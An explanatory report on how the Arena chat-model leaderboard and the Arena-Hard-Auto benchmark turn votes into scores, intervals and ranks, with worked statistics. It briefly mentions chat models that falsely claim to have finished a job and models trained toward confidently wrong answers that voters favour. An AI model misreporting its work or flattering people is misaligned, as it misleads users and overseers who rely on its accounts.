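# Arena leaderboards and the Arena-Hard benchmark as measures of chat-model quality

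## What are Arena and Arena-Hard, and why were they built?

Arena is a public website that ranks AI chat models by popular vote. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. Arena uses millions of these votes to calculate each model's score and position on a leaderboard. Arena-Hard is an automatic test from the same research team. It gives a model a fixed set of difficult requests, and another AI model judges the answers in place of human voters. Developers quote scores from both when they release a model, usually as evidence that it is better than its rivals.

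### Chat models and tests with fixed answers

A chat model is a program that replies in ordinary language to whatever a person types, which is called the prompt. It is built on a language model, a system that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and is trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. ChatGPT, which OpenAI opened to the public in late 2022, made chat models familiar.

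The most common way to test language models is to give each one the same questions and count how many replies match an answer key. MMLU, for instance, is a benchmark (a standard set of tasks for comparing systems) made up of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. Another benchmark, GSM-8K, consists of arithmetic word problems. These tests are cheap to run, and anyone can repeat them.

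Exam-style benchmarks fit conversation badly, however. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng et al., 2024), the paper that describes the voting site, argues that exam questions are not open-ended, so they miss the back-and-forth of real use. The questions also stay the same from year to year, so they eventually appear in new models' training data, and a high score may then reflect memory. Many complex tasks also have no definitive right answer to grade against.

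Suppose a tenant asks a chat model for a polite but firm letter to a landlord about a broken boiler. Thousands of different letters would do, some much better than others, so no answer key could list them all. A multiple-choice question on tenancy law tests whether the model can identify the relevant rule, but not whether it can write the letter.

Fresh questions solve only part of this problem. Chiang and colleagues sorted benchmarks by whether the questions come from a fixed list or a live source, and by whether responses are scored against a known correct answer or by human preference. Weekly programming contests supply new problems that no model can have memorised, but each problem still has a correct solution. The letter to the landlord has no correct answer to check against, so a person or a model has to judge it.

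### Asking people, or asking another model

People are the obvious judges of chat models, but they use rating scales differently. Two people might give the same answer seven and nine out of ten, and a website cannot train all its anonymous visitors to score consistently. Chiang and colleagues therefore asked each visitor only which of two answers was better.

Arena calls each of these comparisons a battle. A visitor writes a prompt on any topic, and two unnamed models reply side by side. The visitor votes for the better reply or, if undecided, can continue the conversation, declare a tie or reject both answers. The models' names appear after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the ranking, which keeps a model from winning on reputation. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method, then converts each chat model's wins and losses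 into an Arena score.

A vote records a preference but not the reason for it. The voter may have checked every fact in both answers, or may have skimmed them and liked the tone of one. In the data that Chiang and colleagues described, conversations averaged 1.3 turns, so most visitors voted on a first reply.

The alternative is a judge model, a language model that is given the prompt and both answers and told to decide which answer is better. It is available at any hour, costs little, and can compare answers to the same prompts for every model under test. But its verdicts replace human ones, so they are useful only to the extent that they agree with what people would choose. It can also have biases, such as favoring answers from its own family of models.

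Two earlier automatic tests of this sort, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, served as points of comparison for Arena-Hard. MT-Bench tests a model in multi-turn conversations, and OpenAI's GPT-4 grades the replies. The Arena team added it to their leaderboard in June 2023 with LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 8)*. AlpacaEval gives a model a fixed list of single instructions, and a judge model compares each answer with a reference model's.

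### Human preference as a training target

Preferences like those Arena collects also shape chat models before any public test. A developer gathers pairs of answers to the same prompt, has people mark the one they prefer, and uses these choices to train a reward model. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, which is higher for the kinds of answers people tended to prefer. The chat model then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the chat model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and Zhang's *LMArena*, a company profile from the research arm of the investment firm Contrary, describes it as a standard technique. Training and testing can therefore miss the same faults. If people prefer confident answers even when the confidence is misplaced,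 the reward model gives those answers higher scores, the chat model learns to produce them, and Arena voters choose them. The platform, then called LMArena, also said in a June 2025 introduction for new users that it shares some of its data with developers so that they can improve their models.

### From student project to company

Arena grew out of its founders' dissatisfaction with using a language model to judge chat models. In early 2023, a group of students at the University of California, Berkeley, built a chat model named Vicuna by training Meta's language model LLaMA on conversations that people had held with ChatGPT and shared online. The students belonged to LMSYS, a research collective based at the university. One of them, Wei-Lin Chiang, recalled in *In The Arena*, a profile published by Arena's investor Felicis, that they wanted to show Vicuna was better than a similar model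 from Stanford. They first used GPT-4 as the judge. According to Arena's founding blog post, this worked up to a point but offered no good way to rate a growing number of models and add new ones as they appeared.

So the students asked the public to vote. Their founding post, *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023), released the first leaderboard on 3 May 2023, based on about a week of votes. It rated models with the Elo system, which is also used in chess. Quinn reports 30,000 votes in the first month, far more than the students had expected. By January 2024, Chiang and colleagues had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users on more than 50 models, and 77% of the conversations were in English.

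In 2024, developers began testing unreleased models on the site. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the company today, told Quinn that traffic rose about tenfold after OpenAI tested a model there before releasing it. In September of that year, the project moved to its own address, lmarena.ai, from which it took the name LMArena. LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024) gave independence and long-term growth as the reasons for the move. The founders set up a company in April 2025 because, according to Angelopoulos, the platform could not have found the staff and money it needed as a university project.

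LMArena renamed itself Arena on 28 January 2026. Arena said in its announcement that it had outgrown the "LM", which stood for language model. The site by then also ranked systems that generate images and video. Older papers and press reports use the platform's earlier names.

Arena has grown rapidly since 2025. It counted just over 3 million votes in April 2025, and by 29 June 2026 it reported more than 82 million votes, 700 million conversations and 10 million monthly users. In October 2026 it said it had tens of millions of monthly visitors, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家 (*短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元*, 2026).

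LMArena announced in January 2026 that it had gathered 50 million votes since the previous May, but that figure combined text, images, video, web search and web development. The total is therefore a poor guide to how many votes the ranking of chat models is based on, let alone how many any one model received. There is only about one vote for every eight or nine conversations, partly because visitors can also chat for free with a single model of their choice, where there is nothing to vote on.

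### The return of the judge model

In April 2024, a year after the students had given up on using GPT-4 as a judge, the Arena team released Arena-Hard, a test that again relied on a judge model. Human votes were a good way to rank finished models, but they came in too slowly to guide development. A company training a chat model saves many intermediate versions and wants to know within hours which one is best. In early 2024 Arena was collecting one to two thousand votes a day across all models, and the average model had about 8,000. Collecting that many for one more model would have taken all of the site's votes for four to eight days.

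Arena-Hard costs about $25 to run, according to Arena's announcement. The team drew 500 demanding prompts from 200,000 that visitors had typed into the voting site. The model under test answers all 500, and a judge model compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model, which in the first version was an early release of GPT-4. The score is the estimated percentage of comparisons the tested model wins, so a model on a par with the baseline would score about 50.

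The team mainly wanted the test's results to agree with the ranking by human voters and to tell models of similar strength apart with confidence, a property the team named separability. MT-Bench did much worse on separability, so it was poorly suited to choosing between two good versions of the same model.

To check the first aim, the team treated Arena's human ranking as the truth that an automatic test should predict. This was reasonable for a test they offered as a cheap substitute for the vote, but it limits what a good result can prove. A judge model that matched Arena's voters perfectly would also reproduce their mistakes, so Arena-Hard cannot independently confirm that the voters chose well.

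### Three similar names

Arena's Hard Prompts category is easy to confuse with Arena-Hard. Each category on Arena's text leaderboard ranks models on only some of the battles, and Hard Prompts covers those in which the visitor's prompt was demanding. People cast all the votes in it. Arena-Hard, whose full name is Arena-Hard-Auto, is an automatic test with no human voting. The name "Arena-Hard" first referred to the team's procedure for picking prompts, but most people now use it for the test, as the rest of this report does.

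| | Arena leaderboard (text) | Hard Prompts category | Arena-Hard-Auto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Whatever visitors type | The demanding ones among them | A fixed set, 500 in the first version |
| Who decides | Visitors | Visitors | A judge model |
| Opponent | Other models on the site | Other models on the site | One baseline model |
| Result | Arena score | Arena score from these battles only | Estimated win rate against the baseline |

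A model can do well on one of these measures and less well on another without contradiction. A high rank in Arena's Hard Prompts category means that people who typed difficult requests tended to prefer the model's answers. A high Arena-Hard score means that a particular judge model preferred its answers to those of a particular, possibly quite old, opponent. A company that advertises an "Arena Hard" result of 85 is quoting the automatic test, since Arena scores use a scale like chess ratings and usually have four digits.

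### What a reader needs to know about either number

To interpret an Arena or Arena-Hard score, readers first need to know who judged the answers, which prompts were used, which models were compared, and how much the result could be due to chance. Most of this can be worked out from the published rules and some arithmetic. It is harder to tell what the judgments reflect. Voters and judge models may respond to accuracy, but also to length, layout or a friendly tone, and developers who know this can optimize for those qualities.

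Arena's statements differ on whether a high rank indicates usefulness, meaning how much a model improves the result of a person's task. In June 2025, LMArena wrote that its leaderboard was meant to show "which AI models people genuinely prefer". When it announced its new name seven months later, it described the site's data as "signals of real-world utility". The votes are direct evidence only of preference. The Next Web (2026) also reported that the ranking concerns what people prefer and does not establish that an answer is correct.

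Arena has since added measurements beyond voter preference. HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) lists factual accuracy and the ability to carry out tasks as an agent. Arena also has a new Alignment Index, which covers failings such as falsely claiming to have finished a job. Voters can easily miss a false claim like that, because they compare two replies on a screen and vote before either has been put to use.

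## How do blind votes become a score?

### From a click to a counted vote

When a visitor asks Arena for a letter to a landlord, two hidden models answer as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can vote for either answer, declare a tie or reject the pair as "both are bad". Any of these four votes ends the battle. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of how voters' standards have risen, describes this kind of battle as the site's main mode. If the visitor types a follow-up after voting, Arena draws two new models, even though the chat stays open.

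The visitor compares two model configurations. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the platform's rules as of April 2026, allows a developer to choose its model's system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before the visitor's first message. One model can also have several leaderboard entries at different reasoning settings, which control how much it works through a problem before answering. In November 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had two entries, seven points apart.

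Arena doesn't count every vote. A keyword filter discards conversations that contain the name of a model or its developer, because a voter who has read "I am Claude" is no longer voting blind. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records several filters added in 2025. One drops requests for images that visitors sent to text models by mistake. Another drops the rare battles in which both answers came from the same model, which can happen when the site briefly runs that model from two sources. A third excludes people whose voting patterns are statistically unusual. In January 2026 Arena began to apply its filters more consistently to all votes, and the rankings barely changed.

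For each remaining battle, the basic calculation needs only the names of models A and B and the winner. Arena recalculates all the scores together from these records. A new model needs at least 1,000 votes before it appears on the leaderboard.

### What a gap in points means

The simplest ranking would list models by the share of battles they won. That would flatter any model that happened to meet weak opponents. Chiang and colleagues chose the Bradley-Terry model instead, which dates from 1952. It gives each chat model a single strength, written θ (theta), and assumes that the chance of one model beating another depends only on the difference between their strengths:

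P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_A − θ_B)))

Two equally strong models each have a 50% chance. As the gap widens, the stronger model's chance approaches 100% but never reaches it.

To turn strengths into Arena scores, the platform multiplies each θ by 400/ln 10, or about 173.7, and adds a constant. If d is A's lead over B in points, the formula becomes:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

| Lead in points | Expected win rate of the higher model |
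|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% |
| 2 | 50.3% |
| 20 | 52.9% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% |

A 400-point lead corresponds to odds of ten to one. The number 400 has no meaning of its own, and Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil call the rescaling "purely cosmetic" in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*. Adding 500 points to every model's score would not change any predicted win rate, so a model with a score of 1500 is not "twice as good" as one with 750. Scores on the text and web development leaderboards also can't be compared with each other, because they come from separate sets of battles.

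On 22 November 2026, the text leaderboard covered 427 models and 9.2 million votes (Arena, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 1,520, then Gemini 4 Neon and Meta's Muse Wonder with 1,512 each. Carbon's seven-point lead over Argon corresponds to a win rate of 51.0%. Carbon should win only about 55% of battles against the fifteenth-place model, which is 34 points behind it, but about 78% against Granite 4.1 8B, a small IBM model with 1,305 points.

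### From wins to strengths

The formula turns strengths into win rates, but Arena starts with the votes and has to work out the models' strengths from them. It does this with logistic regression, a standard method for estimating what makes an outcome more or less likely.

A program starts with trial strengths and uses the formula to calculate the probability of each actual result. It then adjusts the strengths to make the whole set of results as probable as possible. It does this by minimising a total penalty, to which each result adds the negative logarithm of its probability. A result adds 0.45 if the formula gave the winner a 64% chance, and 1.02 if it gave the winner a 36% chance. Strengths that make many of the results upsets therefore produce a high total penalty.

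In this invented example, three models, A, B and C, have 100 battles per pair. The last column counts each tie as half a win for each model.

| Pair | First model wins | Second model wins | Ties | Result with ties split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 50 | 30 | 20 | 60–40 |
| B against C | 52 | 32 | 16 | 60–40 |
| A against C | 65 | 15 | 20 | 75–25 |

A 60–40 result gives odds of 1.5 to 1, which correspond to a lead of about 70 points. If A leads B by about 70 points and B leads C by the same amount, A should lead C by about 141. But A beat C by 75 to 25, or three to one, which on its own would mean a lead of 191 points. No set of three strengths can reproduce all three results exactly, so the regression finds the strengths that fit them best overall.

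When every pair has fought equally often, the best compromise has a convenient property: each model's expected number of wins equals its actual number. A has 135 wins (60 + 75), B has 100 (40 + 60) and C has 65 (25 + 40). The strengths that meet this condition put A 86 points above B, and B 86 points above C. If B's score is set at 1000, the results are:

| Model | Wins out of 200 | Fitted score |
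|---|---|---|
| A | 135 | 1086 |
| B | 100 | 1000 |
| C | 65 | 914 |

With these scores, the formula predicts that A beats B 62.1% of the time and C 72.9% of the time. Over 100 battles against each, that comes to 135 wins, the number A actually won. A's lead over C is 172 points, between the 141 implied by the other two results and the 191 implied by the battles between A and C.

A new model, D, has faced only C and has beaten it 60–40. D's score is about 984, below B's 1000, even though B has won only 50% of its battles, because all of D's wins came against the weakest model. The regression also predicts how D would do against A, although the two have never met. Such predictions make it possible to rank hundreds of models without collecting many votes on every pair. They assume that a single strength describes a model against every opponent, which can be false.

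### What happens to ties

Of the 1,374,996 comparisons that Arena had collected by September 2024, 20.4% were ties, according to *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024). The original Bradley-Terry model assigns probabilities only to a win and a loss, so the Arena team counts a tie as half a win and half a loss. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) explains that each tied battle becomes two rows in the data, each with half the usual weight, and each model wins in one of them.

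A tie is evidence that two models are equally strong, so it raises the lower-rated model's score and lowers the higher-rated model's.

This treatment of ties is simple, but it loses information. Two models that tie in all 100 of their battles end up level, as do two models that never tie and win 50 battles each, although the first pair probably write very similar answers and the second pair may write very different ones. This loss is tolerable for a leaderboard that is only meant to show relative strength. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* compares Arena's convention with two older models, Rao-Kupper and Davidson, that give a tie its own probability. Such a model can predict how often two chat models will tie as well as which is stronger.

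Arena scores measure only differences between models, so they cannot capture a visitor's judgment that both answers are bad. A "both are bad" vote can count at most as a tie and cannot lower both models' scores at once. If every model became worse by the same amount, visitors might press that button far more often, but the scores would not change.

### Why Arena stopped using Elo

Elo, the system behind Arena's first leaderboard, turns a gap in ratings into a win rate with the same formula as above, but it arrives at the ratings differently. It updates them after every game:

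new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The expected result is the win probability before the game, and K sets how far one game can move a rating. Chess typically uses a K of 32 for novices and 16 for experienced players, according to *Elo Uncovered* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023).

Because each Elo update starts from the previous rating, recent games count for more than old ones. Suppose two models both start at 1000, with K at 32. Model A wins the first ten battles and model B wins the next ten. Each has won half, but Elo leaves B about 130 points ahead, which implies that B should win 68% of future battles. If B's ten wins come first, A finishes 130 points ahead instead. The Bradley-Terry fit gives the two models equal ratings in either order.

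Emphasising recent games makes sense for people, since a chess player who lost in January and wins in June has probably improved. A chat model with fixed weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) does not improve between battles, so the order of its wins is noise.

Real battles rarely fall into such neat streaks, so Boubdir and colleagues tested less extreme sequences. They simulated 1,000 battles between two models, then shuffled the order without changing any result. When the better model won at least 60% of the time, it stayed ahead whatever the order. When its win rate was close to 50%, as in the contests that matter at the top of a leaderboard, a single ordering could put the worse model ahead, and a larger K made this more likely. Averaging the ratings over 100 or more orderings largely solved the problem.

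Arena had tried to choose a K that would keep ratings steady and still let new models rise quickly, and ended up with a similar remedy, averaging the ratings from 1,000 random orderings of its battles. The scores were stable, but the confidence intervals were too wide because they measured how much the rating from a single ordering could vary. In December 2023 Chiang and colleagues announced the change to Bradley-Terry. They pointed out that Elo lets chess organisations update ratings game by game without a central record, whereas Arena has the full history of its battles and can use it all at once. The average scores and the ranking hardly changed, but the intervals became more accurate.

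The new method required the team to decide what counts as one model. It had been combining votes for the March and June 2023 releases of GPT-4. Scored separately, the March release had 1201 points and the June release 1152, a gap that corresponds to a 57% win rate for the March release. Voters may have preferred the March release, but the team also considered that the site's users had changed, or that the March release had never faced the newest models. To find out, the team put the March release back on the site, and it was still doing well after 1,000 new votes. Models that a company runs on its own servers can also change without notice, so the team ties each entry to a dated version where the developer offers one.

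### How Arena chooses the pairs

Votes are scarce, and some are more informative than others. If two models have already met 10,000 times, one more battle between them adds almost no information. Chiang and colleagues designed a sampling rule that favours the pairs for which an extra vote would reduce uncertainty most. If two pairs have equally variable results, but one has had 100 battles and the other 10,000, the rule is about 1,000 times as likely to pick the first.

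They tested the rule by simulating votes from model strengths fitted to 213,576 real votes. Random sampling needed 6,800 votes to estimate the win rates of all the pairs to a given precision, and the new rule needed 4,400. Estimating the scores took 17,200 votes with random sampling and 16,400 with the new rule, a saving of only 5%. The saving is small because a score draws on all of a model's battles, so it matters less which opponents the model has faced.

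Under the current, simpler policy, public models usually have an equal chance of selection, but Arena raises the odds for new models, which need votes quickly, and for leading ones, which make the site more attractive to visitors. Every battle includes at least one public model, and at least 20% of battles include only public models. The exact weights LMArena published in May 2025 made a new model five times as likely to appear as an ordinary one until it had 3,000 votes, and a top-ten model three times as likely.

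Uneven sampling can distort the scores. In the example above, A's lead over C was a compromise between their direct battles and their results against B. Suppose A and C had met 1,000 times instead of 100, with A still winning 75%. Their direct battles would then dominate the calculation, and A's lead would grow from 172 points to 188, even though no pair's win rate had changed. Arena prevents this by weighting each battle by the inverse of its pair's chance of selection. If a pair is ten times as likely to appear, each of its votes counts for a tenth as much, and the lead returns to 172.

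Arena states that the scores "remain unbiased" however it sets the sampling odds. This fairly describes the correction, but the weighting can make the scores noisier, because a pair of models that has rarely been compared gets a large weight on very few votes.

Outsiders can check these calculations. In December 2025 LMArena released Arena-Rank, the software behind all its leaderboards, as a free Python package. It replaced older public code that the team had stopped maintaining when it left the university. Arena-Rank includes the weighting and runs more than 30 times as fast as the old version. A few lines of code can produce a ranking with confidence intervals from the roughly 140,000 battles that LMArena published in July 2025. Those battles are only a fraction of the full data, so the result will not match the official leaderboard exactly.

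### Where the plus-or-minus comes from

According to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), Claude Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, led the text leaderboard in the first week of September 2026 with 1507 ±5 points from 27,189 votes. Different visitors with different prompts would have produced a slightly different score, so the ±5 gives a confidence interval, here 1502 to 1512. Arena uses 95% intervals, which means that if the voting were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals should contain the score that an unlimited number of votes would give.

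A short calculation comes close to the published figure. A battle between models of similar strength can reasonably be treated as a coin toss, which has a standard deviation (a measure of how much results vary) of 0.5. The average of 27,189 tosses has a standard deviation of 0.5/√27,189, or 0.30 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 times as far in each direction, so Claude Fable 5's win rate is uncertain by about ±0.59 percentage points. Near a 50% win rate, one Arena point corresponds to 0.144 percentage points, so the uncertainty in the score is 0.59/0.144, or about ±4.1 points.

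The same steps give a margin of error for any model's score of roughly 681 divided by the square root of its number of votes. The published intervals from that week fit this estimate fairly well.

| Model | Votes | Rule of thumb | Published interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 2,906 | ±12.6 | ±11 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (High) | 5,125 | ±9.5 | ±9 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 13,346 | ±5.9 | ±6 |
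| Claude Fable 5 | 27,189 | ±4.1 | ±5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | 72,099 | ±2.5 | ±4 |

The rule gives margins that are slightly too wide for models with few votes, probably because of ties. Counting a tie as one half reduces the variance of the results. If a fifth of battles are ties, the estimated margin for Claude Fable 5.1 falls from ±12.6 to ±11.3. For models with many votes, the margins are too narrow because the rule assumes the opponents' scores are known, although Arena has to estimate them too, and leaves out the extra noise from weighting.

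The interval shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so halving it takes four times as many votes. A model that has just reached the minimum of 1,000 votes has an interval of roughly ±20 points. One more win, such as a vote from the visitor who asked for the landlord letter, would raise Claude Fable 5's score by only about a hundredth of a point. It would raise the score of a model with 1,000 votes by about a third of a point.

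Arena computes its own intervals with a more careful version of this calculation. Chiang and colleagues compared two methods, the bootstrap and the sandwich estimator. The bootstrap repeatedly draws a new set of votes at random from the real ones and recalculates the scores to see how much they vary. The sandwich estimator is a formula that gives the interval directly and stays valid in large samples even if the Bradley-Terry model is only approximately true. They chose the sandwich estimator because its intervals were narrower in large samples. They also checked it on simulated votes with known model strengths. The intervals contained the true strengths about as often as they should, however many models took part, though they grew wider as the number of models rose.

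LMArena also uses the confidence intervals to publish a rank spread, the range of places a model could hold given the uncertainty in all the scores. Both the intervals and the rank spread account only for chance variation in the votes. If all voters share a bias, collecting more votes makes the estimate of the biased score more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

### Correcting for an unwanted influence

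Arena can remove some biases by adding a term to the regression. The ordinary formula explains each result by the difference between two strengths. The extended version also includes something else about the battle that may have affected the vote:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(d + b·x)/400))

Here x describes the circumstance, and b is its effect in points. For example, x could be 1 if the circumstance favours A, −1 if it favours B, and 0 if it favours neither. The regression estimates b from the votes at the same time as the models' strengths. The leaderboard then shows the strengths without the b·x term.

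Arena made a change of this kind on 12 May 2026, when it began to count votes from an experiment called Battles in Direct. Since March, Arena had been turning 10% of direct chats, the conversations with a single model, into battles between two randomly chosen models. The change brought in many more votes per day, which narrows the intervals. It also changed the mix of prompts, because these battles begin mid-conversation and tend to involve longer and harder requests, more often about coding. Arena discards a battle if the visitor skips the vote, so each remaining one has a clear winner.

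The new votes had two biases that Arena had not seen before. Voters favoured the answer on the left. They also favoured models from the same organisation as the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term for each bias to the text, vision, search and document leaderboards.

The bias towards the left has a limited effect on scores, because a model that appears on the left in about half of its battles gains from it about as often as it loses. The second bias does not cancel out, since it helps any developer whose models people often choose for direct chats.

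Suppose two models are equally strong, but one wins 54% of battles when a model from its own company wrote the earlier turns, which is equivalent to a 28-point lead. If half of its battles were like this and Arena made no correction, its score would be about 14 points too high. In November 2026, a difference of that size separated first place from third. With the extra term, the regression attributes the 28 points to who wrote the earlier turns and gives the two models equal scores.

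The regression can separate a model's strength from its advantage only because the same models also appear in battles without the advantage. If a company's models competed only in chats that its other models had begun, no calculation could distinguish strong models from favoured ones. A single term in the regression removes only the average effect, and the bias may be stronger for some companies or kinds of prompt than for others.

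Someone also has to decide whether the influence is unwanted. A model from the same company may win partly because voters like a familiar tone, but it may also be better at continuing a conversation that a closely related model began. The regression cannot separate these effects, so the correction removes both. Style control, which uses extra terms to correct for the length and formatting of answers, requires the same decision.

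## When is a difference in rank real?

### Reading the rank spread

Since November 2025, Arena's leaderboards have shown each model's raw rank and rank spread. The raw rank is the model's position when all models are sorted by score, and the rank spread is the range from its best possible rank to its worst.

Arena calculates a model's best place as one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. The worst place is one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own. In LMArena's example with five models, model C has the third-highest score. Only A's interval lies entirely above C's, so C's best place is second. The intervals of A, B, D and E all reach above the bottom of C's, so its worst place is fifth.

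These rows come from an Arena text ranking of 30 December 2025, which covered 292 models:

| Raw rank | Score | Votes | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1489 ±12 | 2,958 | 1 to 2 |
| 2 | 1466 ±20 | 1,033 | 1 to 11 |
| 3 | 1458 ±14 | 2,105 | 2 to 12 |
| 5 | 1451 ±7 | 10,717 | 2 to 12 |
| 20 | 1406 ±16 | 1,491 | 13 to 52 |

The model in second place has a wide range of possible ranks because it has few votes. The model in fifth place has ten times as many votes but an equally wide range, because many rivals have similar scores. Scores are even closer together further down the leaderboard, where the model in 20th place could rank as low as 52nd.

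To judge whether two models differ, it is safer to compare their score intervals than their rank spreads. Arena's announcement describes two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap, but this rule is too loose. In the table, the spreads of the first and third models both include second place, yet their intervals (1477 to 1501 and 1444 to 1472) do not overlap.

Two models can differ significantly even if their intervals overlap. If each has a margin of ±5 points, the intervals separate only when the gap exceeds 10 points. A standard test of the difference needs a gap of only about 7, because both scores are unlikely to be wrong by the full margin in opposite directions. The rank spread is therefore conservative for any single pair. This helps someone scanning hundreds of models for interesting gaps, because a few large ones will appear by luck.

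### How many votes a gap needs

Suppose two models are compared only with each other, and we count only battles in which the voter picks a winner. How many such battles would it take to show that one model is stronger?

The usual standard has two parts. A 5% significance level means that if the models were equal, the test would wrongly report a difference one time in twenty. A power of 80% means that if the gap is real, the test will detect it four times in five. If p is the stronger model's true win rate, the required number of battles is approximately:

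n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × 0.5)² / (p − 0.5)²

A 20-point lead gives a win rate of 52.875%, which is 0.02875 above one half. Detecting this lead at the 5% level with 80% power takes (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5² / 0.02875², or about 2,400 battles. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level, the 0.84 comes from the 80% power, and 0.5 is the standard deviation of a coin toss.

| Gap in points | Win rate of the stronger model | Decisive direct battles needed |
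|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.3% | about 240,000 |
| 7 | 51.0% | about 19,000 |
| 20 | 52.9% | about 2,400 |
| 34 | 54.9% | about 820 |
| 100 | 64.0% | about 100 |

A useful approximation is 950,000 divided by the square of the gap. The seven-point row matches Gemini 4 Carbon's lead over Gemini 4 Argon in November 2026, and the 34-point row matches its lead over the fifteenth-place model.

Some battles end in a tie or a rejection of both answers, which raises the total number needed. About 64% of the votes analysed in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* were decisive, so 2,400 decisive battles would take about 3,700 battles in all.

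Two particular models rarely meet that often on Arena, which infers most of the gap between them from their results against other opponents. Errors in both scores then add to the error in the gap, so each model needs about twice the number of votes in the table. Detecting a 20-point gap takes about 4,700 decisive votes per model, and detecting a 2-point gap takes about 470,000. Claude Opus 4.6 (High) had 72,099 votes in September 2026. Even if all of them had been decisive, Arena could reliably detect only gaps of about five points or more between two models with that many votes each.

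### When two votes decide first place

These calculations treat all votes alike, but surprising results have more influence on the scores. If the Bradley-Terry formula gives a model a 90% chance of winning, a loss lowers its score nine times as much as a win raises it.

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, deleted the most influential votes and recalculated the scores exactly. In a public set of 57,477 Arena votes, deleting two swapped the first- and second-place models, both versions of GPT-4. In those two votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Deleting three votes was enough to change one of the models in the top five.

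They ran the same check on other rankings:

| Data | Deletions that change first place | Share of all results |
|---|---|---|
| Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| US professional basketball (NBA) games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Arena, judge model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
| Arena for images | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Arena for web development | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Arena for web search | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
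| MT-Bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

This is a worst-case test, and losing two votes at random would almost never change the leader. The basketball result shows that a ranking can be this sensitive even without careless voters. The sensitivity mainly means that the top two competitors were almost level.

Collecting more votes can make a small lead statistically significant, but the lead may still depend on a very small share of them. Suppose two models are compared only with each other, and one leads by two rating points, winning 50.3% of battles. Deleting 0.6% of the battles, all of them wins for the leader, erases the lead whether there were a thousand battles or a million.

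Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench's rankings were more robust because experts judged answers to 80 carefully designed questions. MT-Bench also ranked only six models, so the leaders may have been further apart. Rankings based on human votes were not consistently more fragile than those based on a judge model's votes.

*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) extended the check to adding votes, reversing them and removing a whole model. On the same 57,477 votes, the leader changed after three reversals, five deletions or nine additions. Huang and colleagues had needed only two deletions, so the counts from this kind of search are not guaranteed to be the smallest possible.

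Oyarhoseini and colleagues also tried a stricter test, in which the overtaking model's entire confidence interval had to be above the other model's. This took about 13 times as many changes on average across their datasets. To swap the models in 22nd and 23rd place on Arena, for instance, they had to delete 19 votes instead of two.

The overall ranking was much more stable than any single position in it. Reversing the 30 votes chosen to disrupt the full ranking most changed the order of fewer than 1% of all pairs of models. Randomly changing 30 votes had almost no effect.

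### Similar models break the formula

The Bradley-Terry model assumes the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are available. In the standard counterexample, a commuter is equally likely to take a car or a red bus, and the city then adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical to the red one. Under the assumption, the odds between car and red bus stay even, so each of the three options gets a third of the trips. In reality, the blue bus would mainly replace trips on the red one, and the commuter would still drive about half the time.

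Arena shows only two answers at a time, so its votes cannot test this directly, but they can test the related rule that odds multiply across comparisons. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, then A should beat C at 6 to 1.

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, used 1.8 million Arena votes from April 2023 to August 2024 to test whether two models' results against the same other models predict how often one beats the other. The predictions worked well for unrelated models but failed for related ones. For example, Meta's Llama 3 70B was predicted to beat its smaller sibling, Llama 3 8B, in 60.3% of decisive battles, but it won 64.7% of the 7,797 these battles comprised. That is a lead of about 105 rating points, rather than the predicted 73.

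Votes between two versions of one model were as one-sided as the formula would predict for a score gap 1.37 times as large. This multiplier was 1.26 for models of different sizes from the same generation and 1.12 for other models from the same developer. At 1.37, a predicted win rate of 55% becomes 57%, and 70% becomes 76%. A smaller set of votes from 2025 was also more one-sided than predicted, though each multiplier was less certain.

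One explanation is that similar answers share most of their strengths and faults, so the voter decides on the few details that differ. A slightly better version can then win more consistently than it would against a very different model, where personal taste has more influence. Pairs with more similar wording did produce more one-sided votes, but this does not prove the wording was the cause.

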